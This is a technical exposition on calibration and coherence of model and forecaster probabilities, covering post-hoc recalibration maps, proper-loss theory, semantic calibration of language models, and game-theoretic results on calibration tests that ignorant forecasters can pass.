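Large overlapping groups require far fewer labelled examples, because each example counts towards several groups. If every group contains at least a tenth of all cases, about 8,400 examples give roughly 84 per bin even in the smallest group, however many groups there are. Limiting the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong requires more examples, but the extra number grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the size of the smallest group matters more than how many groups there are.

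Lin and colleagues used smaller calibration sets when they compared one global Platt map with local maps for code revision. Their models fixed bugs, repaired security flaws and revised code in response to reviewers' comments. Each task had between 1,615 and 1,917 calibration examples, which an algorithm clustered by code content and model confidence. The minimum cluster size was set between 50 and 150 examples, so there could be at most 38 clusters. Examples that fitted no cluster received either the global map or no correction.

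Local maps improved calibration mainly on the review-comment task, which suggests that no single curve described how confidence related to correctness there. But the calibration and test examples for that task came from different datasets, while the other two tasks used calibration examples from training data made for the same benchmark as the test examples. For CodeLlama-70B, with the lowest token probability as the confidence, a global map left an ECE of 0.04 on bug fixes and 0.21 on review comments. Some of the error that the local maps corrected may therefore have come from the difference between datasets. Lin and colleagues also reported the best of up to 60 combinations of settings, which could overstate the benefit of local maps.

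A calibration gap between groups shows that the network assigned the same confidence to cases with different actual probabilities. An average over all cases hides this. The gap doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the difference or detected it but left it out of the final score. Engineers can also only test for gaps between groups that a person or a clustering algorithm has separated.

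### Forecasts that contradict each other

The probability axioms constrain forecasts for related events. If exactly one of a set of outcomes will happen, as with an event and its negation, their probabilities must add up to 1. An event also can't be more probable than another event it implies. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the forecast for at least 5% must not be higher than the forecast for at least 1%. Forecasts that satisfy these constraints are coherent.

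Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days in one half of the year and 40% of the days in the other half. A forecaster gives "it will rain" a probability of 0.6 every day, which is calibrated over the year. Asked separately about "it will not rain", the same forecaster says 0.2 in the wet half and 0.6 in the dry half, which is also calibrated. The two probabilities should add up to 1 every day, but they add up to 0.8 in the wet half and 1.2 in the dry half, and equal 1 only when averaged over the year. Comparing them also shows that the forecaster used the season to answer one question and ignored it when answering the other.

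A map that corrects each forecast separately can't bring them into line, and it may drive them further apart. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and had it forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. They used another language model to write related questions for each one, such as its negation. They then applied the AIA Forecaster's correction, which multiplies the log odds by √3:

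| Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1542 | +1.7% |
| Squared error on negation pairs | 0.0468 | 0.0756 | +61.4% |
| Squared error on sets of exclusive outcomes | 0.2237 | 0.2126 | −4.9% |
| Violation where one event implies another | 0.0186 | 0.0196 | +5.3% |

Yuan and colleagues took the multiplier from the earlier system instead of fitting it to these forecasts, so the higher Brier score isn't evidence against fitted maps. The score is consistent with the suggestion that averaging made the AIA Forecaster too cautious, since each forecast here came from a single run and may have needed no stretching. But the model and the questions were also different, so this is only weak support.

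The larger error on negation pairs follows from the algebra. Let z₁ be the log odds the model gives to an event and z₂ the log odds it gives to the negation. The two forecasts are coherent if z₁ + z₂ = 0. If the sum is some other number d, multiplying all log odds by k gives

kz₁ + kz₂ = kd

so the inconsistency grows by the same factor as the log odds. For instance, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 for an event and its negation add up to 1.30. The √3 correction changes them to 0.81 and 0.67, which add up to 1.48.

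In terms of probability, the gap can grow by at most a factor of √3, and its square by at most a factor of 3. It can also shrink, because probabilities near 0 and 1 have little room to move. For example, forecasts of 0.95 and 0.10 add up to 1.05 before the correction and 1.02 after it. Small gaps grow if the forecasts are between about 0.24 and 0.76 and shrink outside that range, so an average increase of 61% is plausible for a set that includes both kinds of forecasts.

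Stretching keeps a coherent negation pair coherent, since d is then zero. Platt scaling with an intercept doesn't. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.36 and 0.19, which no longer sum to 1. An intercept fitted on questions that mostly resolve to "no" is wrong for their negations, which mostly resolve to "yes".

With three or more outcomes, even stretching makes forecasts incoherent. Separate forecasts of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which add up to 0.77. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the error on such sets fell slightly, probably because the original forecasts tended to add up to more than 1. Shrinking every forecast towards zero reduced the same error by 20%, which supports this explanation. The problem doesn't arise if the model gives all the options in one list and the engineer applies the temperature through softmax, which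 always makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Coherence, like calibration, can be added after the forecasts are made. Yuan and colleagues replaced each set of related forecasts with the nearest coherent set, which removed every violation and lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. But this method can make an individual forecast worse. If the forecasts are 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%, the method changes both to 0.45. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, it moves the first forecast away from the correct value.

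Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a second language model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the forecasts together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and the three kinds of inconsistency by 82 to 90%. Without the reasoning, inconsistency fell almost as much, but the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. The second model could make the forecasts agree using little more than the numbers, but it relied much more on the reasoning to work out which forecasts to trust.

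Some incoherence is random variation between runs. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question, the squared error on negation pairs fell by 76%, but the error on sets of exclusive outcomes fell by only 21%. An incoherent pair of single forecasts may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would answer on average, while most of the error on larger sets seems to be systematic.

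Li, He and Li (2026) measured this noise directly in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items with three possible labels each. They asked Jev whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what Jev's variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

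Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities for single labels should average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.38. A calibration test on these yes-or-no questions would detect that bias. A test that asked Jev to choose among the three labels would not, because Jev's probabilities would then always add up to 1. An engineer can compare the two forms of question without knowing the correct answers.

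Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B and obtained its credences in two ways. Its token probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should total 1, missed that total by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both. Its stated probabilities missed by 0.122, usually in the opposite direction, with totals above 1. Because the two methods produced different patterns of incoherence in the same model, neither pattern can simply be a feature of what the model believes, if it believes anything. Some of the incoherence comes from the extraction method, and some may come from the wording of the questions, since Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases.

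Incoherence proves that a set of answers doesn't come from a single assignment of probabilities, but not which answer is wrong. Coherent answers can still be uninformed. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass every one of their tests without reading the items, by answering 1/3 whenever they ask whether a label applies and 2/3 whenever they ask whether it doesn't.

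## What calibration before repair, and the size of the repair, show about training

The separability argument concerns calibration that an engineer adds after training. Some networks are well calibrated before anyone corrects them, so their calibration needs another explanation. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a network's calibration depends on whether a simple correction to its outputs could still lower its loss.

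### A calibrated forecaster leaves nothing to correct

Błasiok and colleagues start from an equivalence. For any strictly proper loss, a forecaster f is perfectly calibrated exactly when

Loss(f) ≤ Loss(κ(f)) for every function κ

where κ replaces each probability with another one and Loss is the expected loss.

To prove this, we can look at all the cases with the same forecast v. If the forecaster is calibrated, a fraction v of them are true. Under a proper loss, no other number gives a lower average loss than v, so no κ can reduce the loss. If the forecaster isn't calibrated, the true fraction differs from v for some forecasts, and a κ that replaces v with the true fraction lowers the loss.

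A forecaster can meet this condition and still be poor, like the one who answered 0.6 to all ten statements in the first example. Training can therefore produce a calibrated model that is far from the best possible forecaster.

No real network is perfectly calibrated, and a network can't easily compute every function κ, especially one that jumps between neighbouring values. The robust version of the result therefore allows only smooth corrections:

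κ(p) = p + η(p), with |η(p) − η(p′)| ≤ |p − p′|

The post-processing gap is the amount by which the best correction of this kind lowers the Brier score. The smooth calibration error is

max over η of the average of (outcome − forecast) × η(forecast)

where η obeys the same condition and stays between −1 and 1. It is large if the forecasts err in a consistent direction over some range. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

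(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

If the average product for some η is β, adding βη to the forecasts changes the Brier score by −2β² plus β² times the average of η². Since η² is at most 1, the score falls by at least β², which gives the lower bound. Cutting off adjusted forecasts below 0 or above 1 never raises the score. For a forecaster who gives 0.6 to tosses of a fair coin, the smooth calibration error is 0.1 and the gap is exactly 0.01.

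Forecaster A from the earlier example gives 0.9 to statements that are true 70% of the time and 0.1 to an equal number that are true 30% of the time. Since η(0.1) and η(0.9) can differ by at most 0.8, the smooth calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. A smooth correction that changes 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the Brier score by 0.04, which is between the bounds of 0.0064 and 0.16.

ECE would not work in this theorem because tiny changes in the forecasts can make it jump. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.499 to a false statement and 0.501 to a true one. With a separate bin for each forecast, the ECE is 0.499, although moving both forecasts by 0.001, to 0.5, would make them perfectly calibrated. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0005.

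A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss if the correction acts on the logit and moves it by at most 4. Temperature scaling is a correction of this kind if T is at least 0.5 and no logit moves by more than 4. It can therefore do little to lower the log loss of a network with a small gap.

### Why training might remove the error first

An engineer could add a few layers to a network and train them to compute the correction κ. If that would noticeably lower the loss on new data, the network could easily be improved. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of the best networks already make such easy improvements, and that ordinary training may find them even without extra layers.

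Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as dividing the last layer's weights and intercepts by T, so the correction needs no extra layer and training can already make it. If a network has minimized its log loss, the best temperature on the training data should be 1.

But the theorem requires a small gap on new data, and low training loss doesn't guarantee one. The image networks of 2017 went through small datasets many times until they fitted almost every example, so the best temperature on the training images was a poor predictor of the best one on new images. Developers train recent models on so much data that lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new cases. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while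 developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves. This is consistent with the experiments by Berta and colleagues, in which calibration on new images worsened in the later epochs while refinement was still improving.

Błasiok and colleagues' proof that training yields calibration covers only an idealized procedure, which minimizes the Brier score plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. Suppose that adding a smooth correction never increases complexity by more than one unit. The chosen forecaster then has a post-processing gap of at most λ, because otherwise adding a correction would have lowered the Brier score by more than it raised the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. Whether standard neural network training behaves like this procedure is an open question, and they call their conjecture about it speculative.

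The last-layer calculation also shows how an engineer could hide a repair. If the engineer divides the last layer's weights by the fitted temperature before releasing the network, the network produces the corrected outputs directly. Someone who receives only the released network can't tell from its outputs whether training or a later adjustment calibrated them.

### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

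The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, claims that logistic regression gives well-calibrated probabilities because it minimizes log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample. Half the cases are false and have a feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1, while the other half are true and have x spread evenly between −1 and 3. A case is therefore always false when x is below −1, always true when x is above 1, and true half the time when x is in between.

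Logistic regression can only make the logit a straight line in x. The best line here goes through zero with a slope of about 1.45, so the forecast rises gradually from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, although the true frequency is 0.5 throughout that range. Just above x = 1, the forecast is still about 0.81, but every case is true. The average gap between forecast and frequency is about 0.12. With a slope of zero, logistic regression could have produced a constant forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated.

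| Forecast | Log loss | Perfectly calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | yes |
| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | no |
| Logistic regression with the best correction κ | 0.347 | yes |

Minimizing the loss moved logistic regression away from a calibrated forecast towards a more useful one. The correction in the last row replaces the forecasts with 0, 0.5 and 1, which requires a step function. Platt scaling would not help, because stretching and shifting a straight line gives another straight line, and training has already fitted the best one. Minimizing a proper loss therefore produces calibration only if the model is flexible enough to compute the correction, as a deep network usually is.

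### Several causes of the same temperature

If a network that has minimized its loss on new data needs no correction, the size of a fitted correction indicates how far training fell short of that minimum. A temperature above 1 means the network's probabilities were too extreme. One cause is overfitting to log loss, as in the CIFAR-100 network. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives this as the classical explanation but notes that modern networks can overfit without doing worse on new data. A high temperature therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the task badly.

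Training on rewards can have the same effect without any overfitting. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 70% likely to be correct and answer B 30% likely, and a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

The expected reward is highest at p = 1, whereas log loss is lowest at p = 0.7. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) generalizes the point to whole responses and concludes that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response. That is slightly too strong, because if several responses are correct, a model gets just as much reward by dividing its probability among them. But the reward still provides no incentive to keep any probability on an answer that might be correct but probably isn't.

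Some of the overconfidence may arise before the reward training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined 64 responses to each question from models before this training. The responses to a question varied too little in their confidence in the final decision for reinforcement learning to select well-calibrated ones. The conversational format can also raise confidence without changing the weights. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

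*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a temperature identifies its cause. In each of five rounds, the researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions and trained it on its own answers. Before training, the model got 57.3% of 600 separate multiple-choice test questions right with an average confidence of 96.3%, so they corrected its confidence with a temperature of about 10.5. They kept that temperature fixed during training and measured how far confidence drifted from accuracy.

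After five rounds of self-training, accuracy and AUROC had barely changed, but the model had become overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. Self-training doesn't have to cause this. If a model learns from exact samples of its own output distribution, the expected change is zero, because the average of ∇ log p under p is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The standard procedure departed from this ideal by training on each answer twice and leaving out the least likely tokens when generating answers. When Sumit and colleagues removed both differences, the average entropy of the model's output (how spread out its token probabilities are) stayed flat instead of falling by 60%, though they ran this version only once.

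They also tried several changes meant to prevent the model from deteriorating:

| Training procedure | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-training | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 |
| Focal loss (less weight on confident tokens) | −0.132 | 0.742 |
| Correct answers replace half the model's own | −0.190 | 0.720 |
| Label smoothing (less extreme targets) | −0.193 | 0.699 |

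Giving the model correct answers and smoothing its targets left it underconfident by almost the same amount, even though the two interventions are very different. An engineer who saw only the new temperature couldn't tell which had been used. The label-smoothing result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three runs.

Other measurements can narrow down the cause. Sumit and colleagues chose temperatures without labels by matching the average entropy of the model's answer probabilities to that of the corrected starting model. This worked nearly as well as fitting on labels for every procedure except label smoothing, perhaps because smoothing changes the shape of the probabilities as well as their scale. A single temperature would also not have revealed that standard self-training reduced accuracy on the most confident fifth of the questions from 86.7% to 80.0%.

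### Caution and its possible causes

A log-odds multiplier above 1 means the forecasts were too close to 0.5. Alur and colleagues attribute their forecasting system's caution to hedging learned from human feedback, but averaging forecasts based on different evidence could also explain it. The same multiplier, √3, worsened the Brier score for Yuan and colleagues, who describe the forecasts they corrected as ensemble means. The multiplier may therefore have failed there for some reason other than a lack of averaging, though the averaged forecasts may have shared most of their evidence.

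*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found more direct signs of hedging. Most of the models it tested gave less extreme probabilities than prediction markets did, even when the prompt included the market prices. However, the comparison covers only markets that resolved to "yes", where a forecaster who leans towards "no" also looks cautious.

Models do not always hedge. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model stated an average confidence of about 50% but was right only 37% of the time. It was overconfident at every sampling temperature used.

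The prompt can affect calibration as much as the training does. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that when the prompt asked for the forecast as part of a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant leaves a 50% forecast unchanged, so correcting this error would require adding an intercept.

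A fitted correction close to zero doesn't rule out large errors either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecaster that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. A Platt map fitted to both sources together could average out the two errors. The researchers added a separate intercept for each source.

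The fitted parameters show the direction and approximate size of the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Finding its cause requires changing one part of training at a time, or comparing a model before and after each stage.

### Why pretrained language models are calibrated on whole answers

Pretraining minimizes log loss on the next token, so it isn't obvious that a model should be calibrated about answers it can phrase in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues measured this calibration by generating 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence in that answer. A model is semantically calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels.

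Suppose a model gives its most frequent answer in 70% of its responses to questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probabilities of all wordings of that answer until they total 60% would reduce the log loss by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, here too, a model is calibrated on its most frequent answers exactly when no such adjustment, chosen according to the model's confidence, lowers the log loss on whole responses.

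A language model would have to make this adjustment one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely however it is worded, the model needs to adjust the first word of the response, so it needs some estimate of how likely each opening is to lead to the answer "Paris". A second theorem shows that, given such estimates, a small circuit can turn the original token probabilities into the adjusted ones. The estimates require the model to predict its own answer, but not to know whether that answer is true.

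This leads to the conjecture that a pretrained model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The link from easy learning to low loss is an assumption, supported by proofs of weaker results. The conjecture doesn't include the converse, so calibration doesn't prove that a model can predict its own answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested it in more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When pretrained models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many models with further training were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

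Three versions of Mistral-7B with the same pretraining provide the comparison that best isolates the training objective. The original and a version tuned on example responses with log loss were fairly well calibrated. A third version, tuned further by direct preference optimization, was much worse. That method trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and it doesn't use a proper loss. This is only one family of models, and Zhu and colleagues found that tuning on example responses usually harmed calibration in LLaMA. A proper loss may not be enough to preserve calibration when the tuning data is limited or differs from the test questions.

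Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture about self-prediction directly by training a small add-on to predict each model's answer distribution from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of response, the models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The add-on never saw the correct answers, so this test can forecast calibration without labels. The evidence so far is a correlation on one set of school maths problems.

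### Calibration that comes with false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar argument to explain why pretrained models state falsehoods. Let A be the set of all texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to A and the share of A in the distribution that the training text comes from. If we multiply the model's probability for every text in A by s and rescale so that the total is 1, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 is

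model's probability of A − true share of A

The size of this slope is δ. Unless δ is zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, so pretraining should make δ small. A small δ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE because it uses only one threshold.

Kalai and colleagues then consider facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Let r be the fraction of the N training examples whose fact appears only once. If every question has at least E possible wrong answers, they prove that, with 99% probability,

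error rate ≥ r − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With r = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, a model with δ = 0 must give a false answer at least 18% of the time, whatever its architecture. A model that avoids these errors, for example by producing "I don't know" much more often than it appears in the training text, must have a large δ. Raw calibration of this kind therefore reflects how closely a model reproduces the distribution of its training text, and a developer may have to give up some of this calibration to make the model more truthful.

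### Calibrated guesses and miscalibrated reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested pretrained models on maths problems, having them answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The models were well calibrated only when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first on school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the responses. If 30 of 50 solutions agree on an answer and the other 20 make different mistakes, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.6, even though it is almost certainly right.

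The theory predicts that calibration can fail here, because a model usually can't tell what its final answer will be before it has worked through the problem. This is also why reasoning helps, as it produces answers that the model couldn't have given immediately. If we used raw calibration to choose between immediate answers and reasoned ones, we would choose the immediate guesses.

Good raw calibration on a large set of questions supports a claim about training. By the theorem, no simple correction would lower the loss much on those questions. Such calibration probably means that training minimized a proper loss and that the result carried over to new questions, unless someone adjusted the outputs or the model's usual confidence just happened to match the difficulty of the test, as it may have for the largest model Shen tested.

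The claim is about averages over many questions and doesn't cover how the model handled any one of them. A credence of 0.7 in the answer to a particular maths problem could come from a partial calculation or from how often similar-looking problems have had that kind of answer. If 70% of such answers are right in both cases, no correction to the outputs would lower the loss in either.

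## Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Two economists proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can still produce calibrated forecasts about it. Unlike a trained network, which has seen many examples of its task, this forecaster starts with no labelled examples.

### Forecasting one day at a time

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day, sees whether it rains, and can use the whole record to choose the next forecast. After many days, a tester groups the days by forecast and compares each forecast with the share of days in its group on which it rained. Each day's chance of rain may depend on everything that has happened before, and it may change in ways that nobody could work out from past weather.

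The statistician Philip Dawid held that forecasters should be judged only on their forecasts and the outcomes. In 1982 he proved that anyone who knows the true process and reports its probabilities will pass the calibration test with probability 1. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) exceeds the forecast by 0.3 with probability 0.7 and falls short by 0.7 with probability 0.3, so the expected error is zero whatever happened on earlier days. Over n days with the same forecast, the errors largely cancel, and the observed frequency typically misses the forecast by no more than about 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000.

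Pomatto explains in *Calibration and Approachability* that a tester would like the calibration test for two reasons. In the long run it never rejects an expert who knows the true process, and the tester doesn't need any theory of the weather to run it.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that, for any margin of error, there is a randomised procedure whose forecasts are calibrated to within that margin, with probability 1, on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days. The procedure uses only the record of past days, so a forecaster can pass the test without knowing anything else about the weather. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without sending it to referees because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper appeared seven years after the technical report.

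The forecaster has to randomise. If a fixed rule determined each forecast from the record, the weather could be rainy whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and dry whenever it was 0.5 or higher. The rain frequency would then be 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for the rest, so each forecast would be wrong by at least 0.5, however long the record grew. A random draw prevents this as long as the weather doesn't depend on the result of the draw.

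Hart gives a short proof that a suitable procedure exists, though the proof doesn't show how to find it. He treats forecasting as a game in which a rainmaker chooses the weather, possibly at random, and tries to spoil the forecaster's calibration. As Dawid showed, a forecaster who knew the rainmaker's plan could be calibrated by announcing the plan's probabilities. In a finite game where both sides can randomise, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that if there is a good reply to each of the opponent's plans, there is also a single randomised plan that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can therefore use that plan without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart's version shows that 1,000 days are enough for an expected gap of at most 0.1 between forecast and frequency, and a million days are enough for a gap of at most 0.01.

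### A procedure with two forecasts

Pomatto gives an explicit procedure for a forecaster who uses only two forecasts, 0.25 and 0.75. Calibration can then only be rough, requiring that it rain on at most half of the days with a forecast of 0.25 and on at least half of the days with a forecast of 0.75.

The forecaster keeps two running totals:

- W is the number of rainy days minus the number of dry days, among days with a forecast of 0.25.
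- S is the number of dry days minus the number of rainy days, among days with a forecast of 0.75.

A positive total means that the forecast has been wrong more often than right. If S is zero or negative, the forecaster says 0.75. If S is positive but W is zero or negative, the forecaster says 0.25. If both are positive, the forecaster says 0.75 with probability W/(W + S) and 0.25 otherwise, and so tends to avoid the forecast with the worse record. Here are eight days, with the totals as they stood each morning:

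| Day | W | S | Chance of saying 0.75 | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | dry |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | rain |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | rain |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | dry |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | rain |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.75 | rain |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | dry |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.25 | dry |

The forecaster has done badly so far. It rained on two of the five days with a forecast of 0.75 and on two of the three days with a forecast of 0.25. But both totals are only 1, and the procedure keeps them small compared with the number of days.

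To see why, consider W² + S² on a day when both totals are positive. If it rains, there is a chance of S/(W + S) that the forecast was 0.25, in which case W² grows by 2W + 1. There is a chance of W/(W + S) that it was 0.75, in which case S² changes by −2S + 1. The expected change is

2WS/(W + S) − 2WS/(W + S) + 1 = 1

If it is dry, the two fractions swap signs and the answer is again 1. If we count only positive totals, the sum also grows by at most 1 on days without a random draw. After 10,000 days the expected sum is therefore at most 10,000, whatever the weather, so neither total will typically be much above 100. If the forecaster said 0.25 on 5,000 of those days, it rained on at most about 51% of them.

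A finer set of forecasts gives closer calibration. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a procedure that uses the forecasts 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. If some forecast has exactly matched the frequency of rain on its days so far, the forecaster repeats it. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little, because a forecast of 0 can't have had too little rain and a forecast of 1 can't have had too much. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. For example, if it has rained on 36% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and 38% of the days with a forecast of 0.4, the errors are 0.06 and 0.02, and the forecaster says 0.3 with probability 1/4 and 0.4 with probability 3/4. The expected gap in the long run is at most 1/(2N), or 0.05 with eleven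 forecasts.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster only repairs the past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow. They suggest that its ease may help explain why well-calibrated forecasters are common. For instance, events that the website FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance happened 9% of the time across 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart don't claim that such forecasters consciously balance their errors. They propose checking whether new errors tend to offset old ones, and without this check their explanation is only a possibility. An expert who knows the true probabilities would not show such offsetting, because each new error would average zero whatever the earlier errors were.

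### How this differs from recalibrating a network

An engineer fits a recalibration map once, on labelled examples, and then applies it unchanged. The rain forecaster starts with no examples but must learn each day's outcome before choosing the next forecast. If the outcomes stopped arriving, the guarantee would no longer hold.

A recalibration map works if predictions with a given score come true as often on new cases as they did on the calibration examples. The rain forecaster's guarantee doesn't require this stability and holds even if an opponent chooses the weather. Foster and Hart point out that one correcting function is enough for data from one point in time, but different times may need different functions.

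The engineer doesn't have to randomise, because the labels of photographs don't depend on the network's predictions. Even in the sequential setting, randomisation is needed only if the test treats forecasts as close as 0.699 and 0.700 as unrelated. Foster and Hart prove that if the tester pools nearby forecasts smoothly, a deterministic rule can be calibrated on every sequence, even when the weather depends on the forecast.

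The rain forecaster has no information about individual days. The forecaster may know nothing about clouds or air pressure, and the procedure would ignore such knowledge anyway. A recalibration map, by contrast, receives the network's score and can preserve any information the score contains about the case.

Temperature scaling and Foster and Vohra's method both achieve calibration by using recorded outcomes, without any understanding of what causes them. A forecaster who always says 0.6 can also be calibrated without looking at individual cases, but only if the overall frequency is 0.6 and stays there. Foster and Vohra's theorem does not require a fixed frequency. It therefore supports a stronger claim than the success of temperature scaling does, because it shows that calibration is possible even without an informative model to correct.

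### Harder tests that the ignorant can still pass

A tester can make the test harder by also checking calibration on different sets of days. If rain falls every second day, a forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is calibrated overall but fails when the tester checks odd and even days separately. Dekel and Feinberg (2004) recount in *A True Expert Knows which Question Should be Asked* that several economists studied tests with such extra checks between 1999 and 2003 and found that an ignorant forecaster can pass many of them too.

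Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result in 2003. It covers every test that meets two conditions:

- The tester reaches a verdict after a finite number of days.
- A forecaster who reports the true process passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that process is.

For any such test and any δ > 0, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew the process could pass by reporting it, and the theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy does almost as well against every process.

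One of Pomatto's examples shows how easy the deception can be. The tester has a benchmark set of probabilities for the next n days and passes a forecaster who gave the observed sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. With two days, there are four possible sequences, and suppose the benchmark gives each of them 1/4. An ignorant forecaster can choose one sequence at random, give it a probability of 0, and give the other three 1/3 each. The forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, which has a probability of 1/4. With ten days there are 1,024 sequences, and the same trick works more than 99.9% of the time. Beating a benchmark on a single sequence therefore needs no knowledge if the tester ignores the size of the victory. (This test would also reject an expert if the benchmark happened to be right, so it isn't a good test in any case.)

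### Tests that can catch an ignorant forecaster

Sandroni's theorem leaves a few ways out, and each of them gives up one of its assumptions.

A tester who is willing to wait indefinitely can use a test that no one can be sure of passing by guessing. Pomatto describes one based on later work by Dekel and Feinberg and by Olszewski and Sandroni. The forecaster first announces probabilities for all future weather. The tester then finds a number n for which the announced probabilities give less than a 1% chance that it rains on every one of the first n days and a dry day comes at some later time. The tester rejects the forecaster if this happens, so an expert fails with a probability below 1%. Suppose an ignorant forecaster chooses at random from a finite list of announcements, and the largest n for any of them is 400. If it rains on each of the first 400 days and a dry day comes later, every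 announcement on the list fails.

This protection is weak, since nobody fails if the first day is dry. Pomatto also reports a stronger theorem, which provides a test where every history, however long, has a continuation that makes a given ignorant strategy certain to fail. Such a test could discourage ignorant forecasters if failing carries a penalty and they judge their prospects by the worst case. A forecaster who thought those continuations unlikely might still take the risk.

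Dekel and Feinberg let the forecaster choose the prediction he is tested on. The tester, Alice, asks a supposed expert, Bob, to name a set of infinite weather sequences that is sure to contain the actual one. The set must be small, so that naming it correctly is hard without knowledge. If Bob knows that it rains each day independently with probability 0.3, he can name the set of sequences in which the frequency of rain approaches 0.3.

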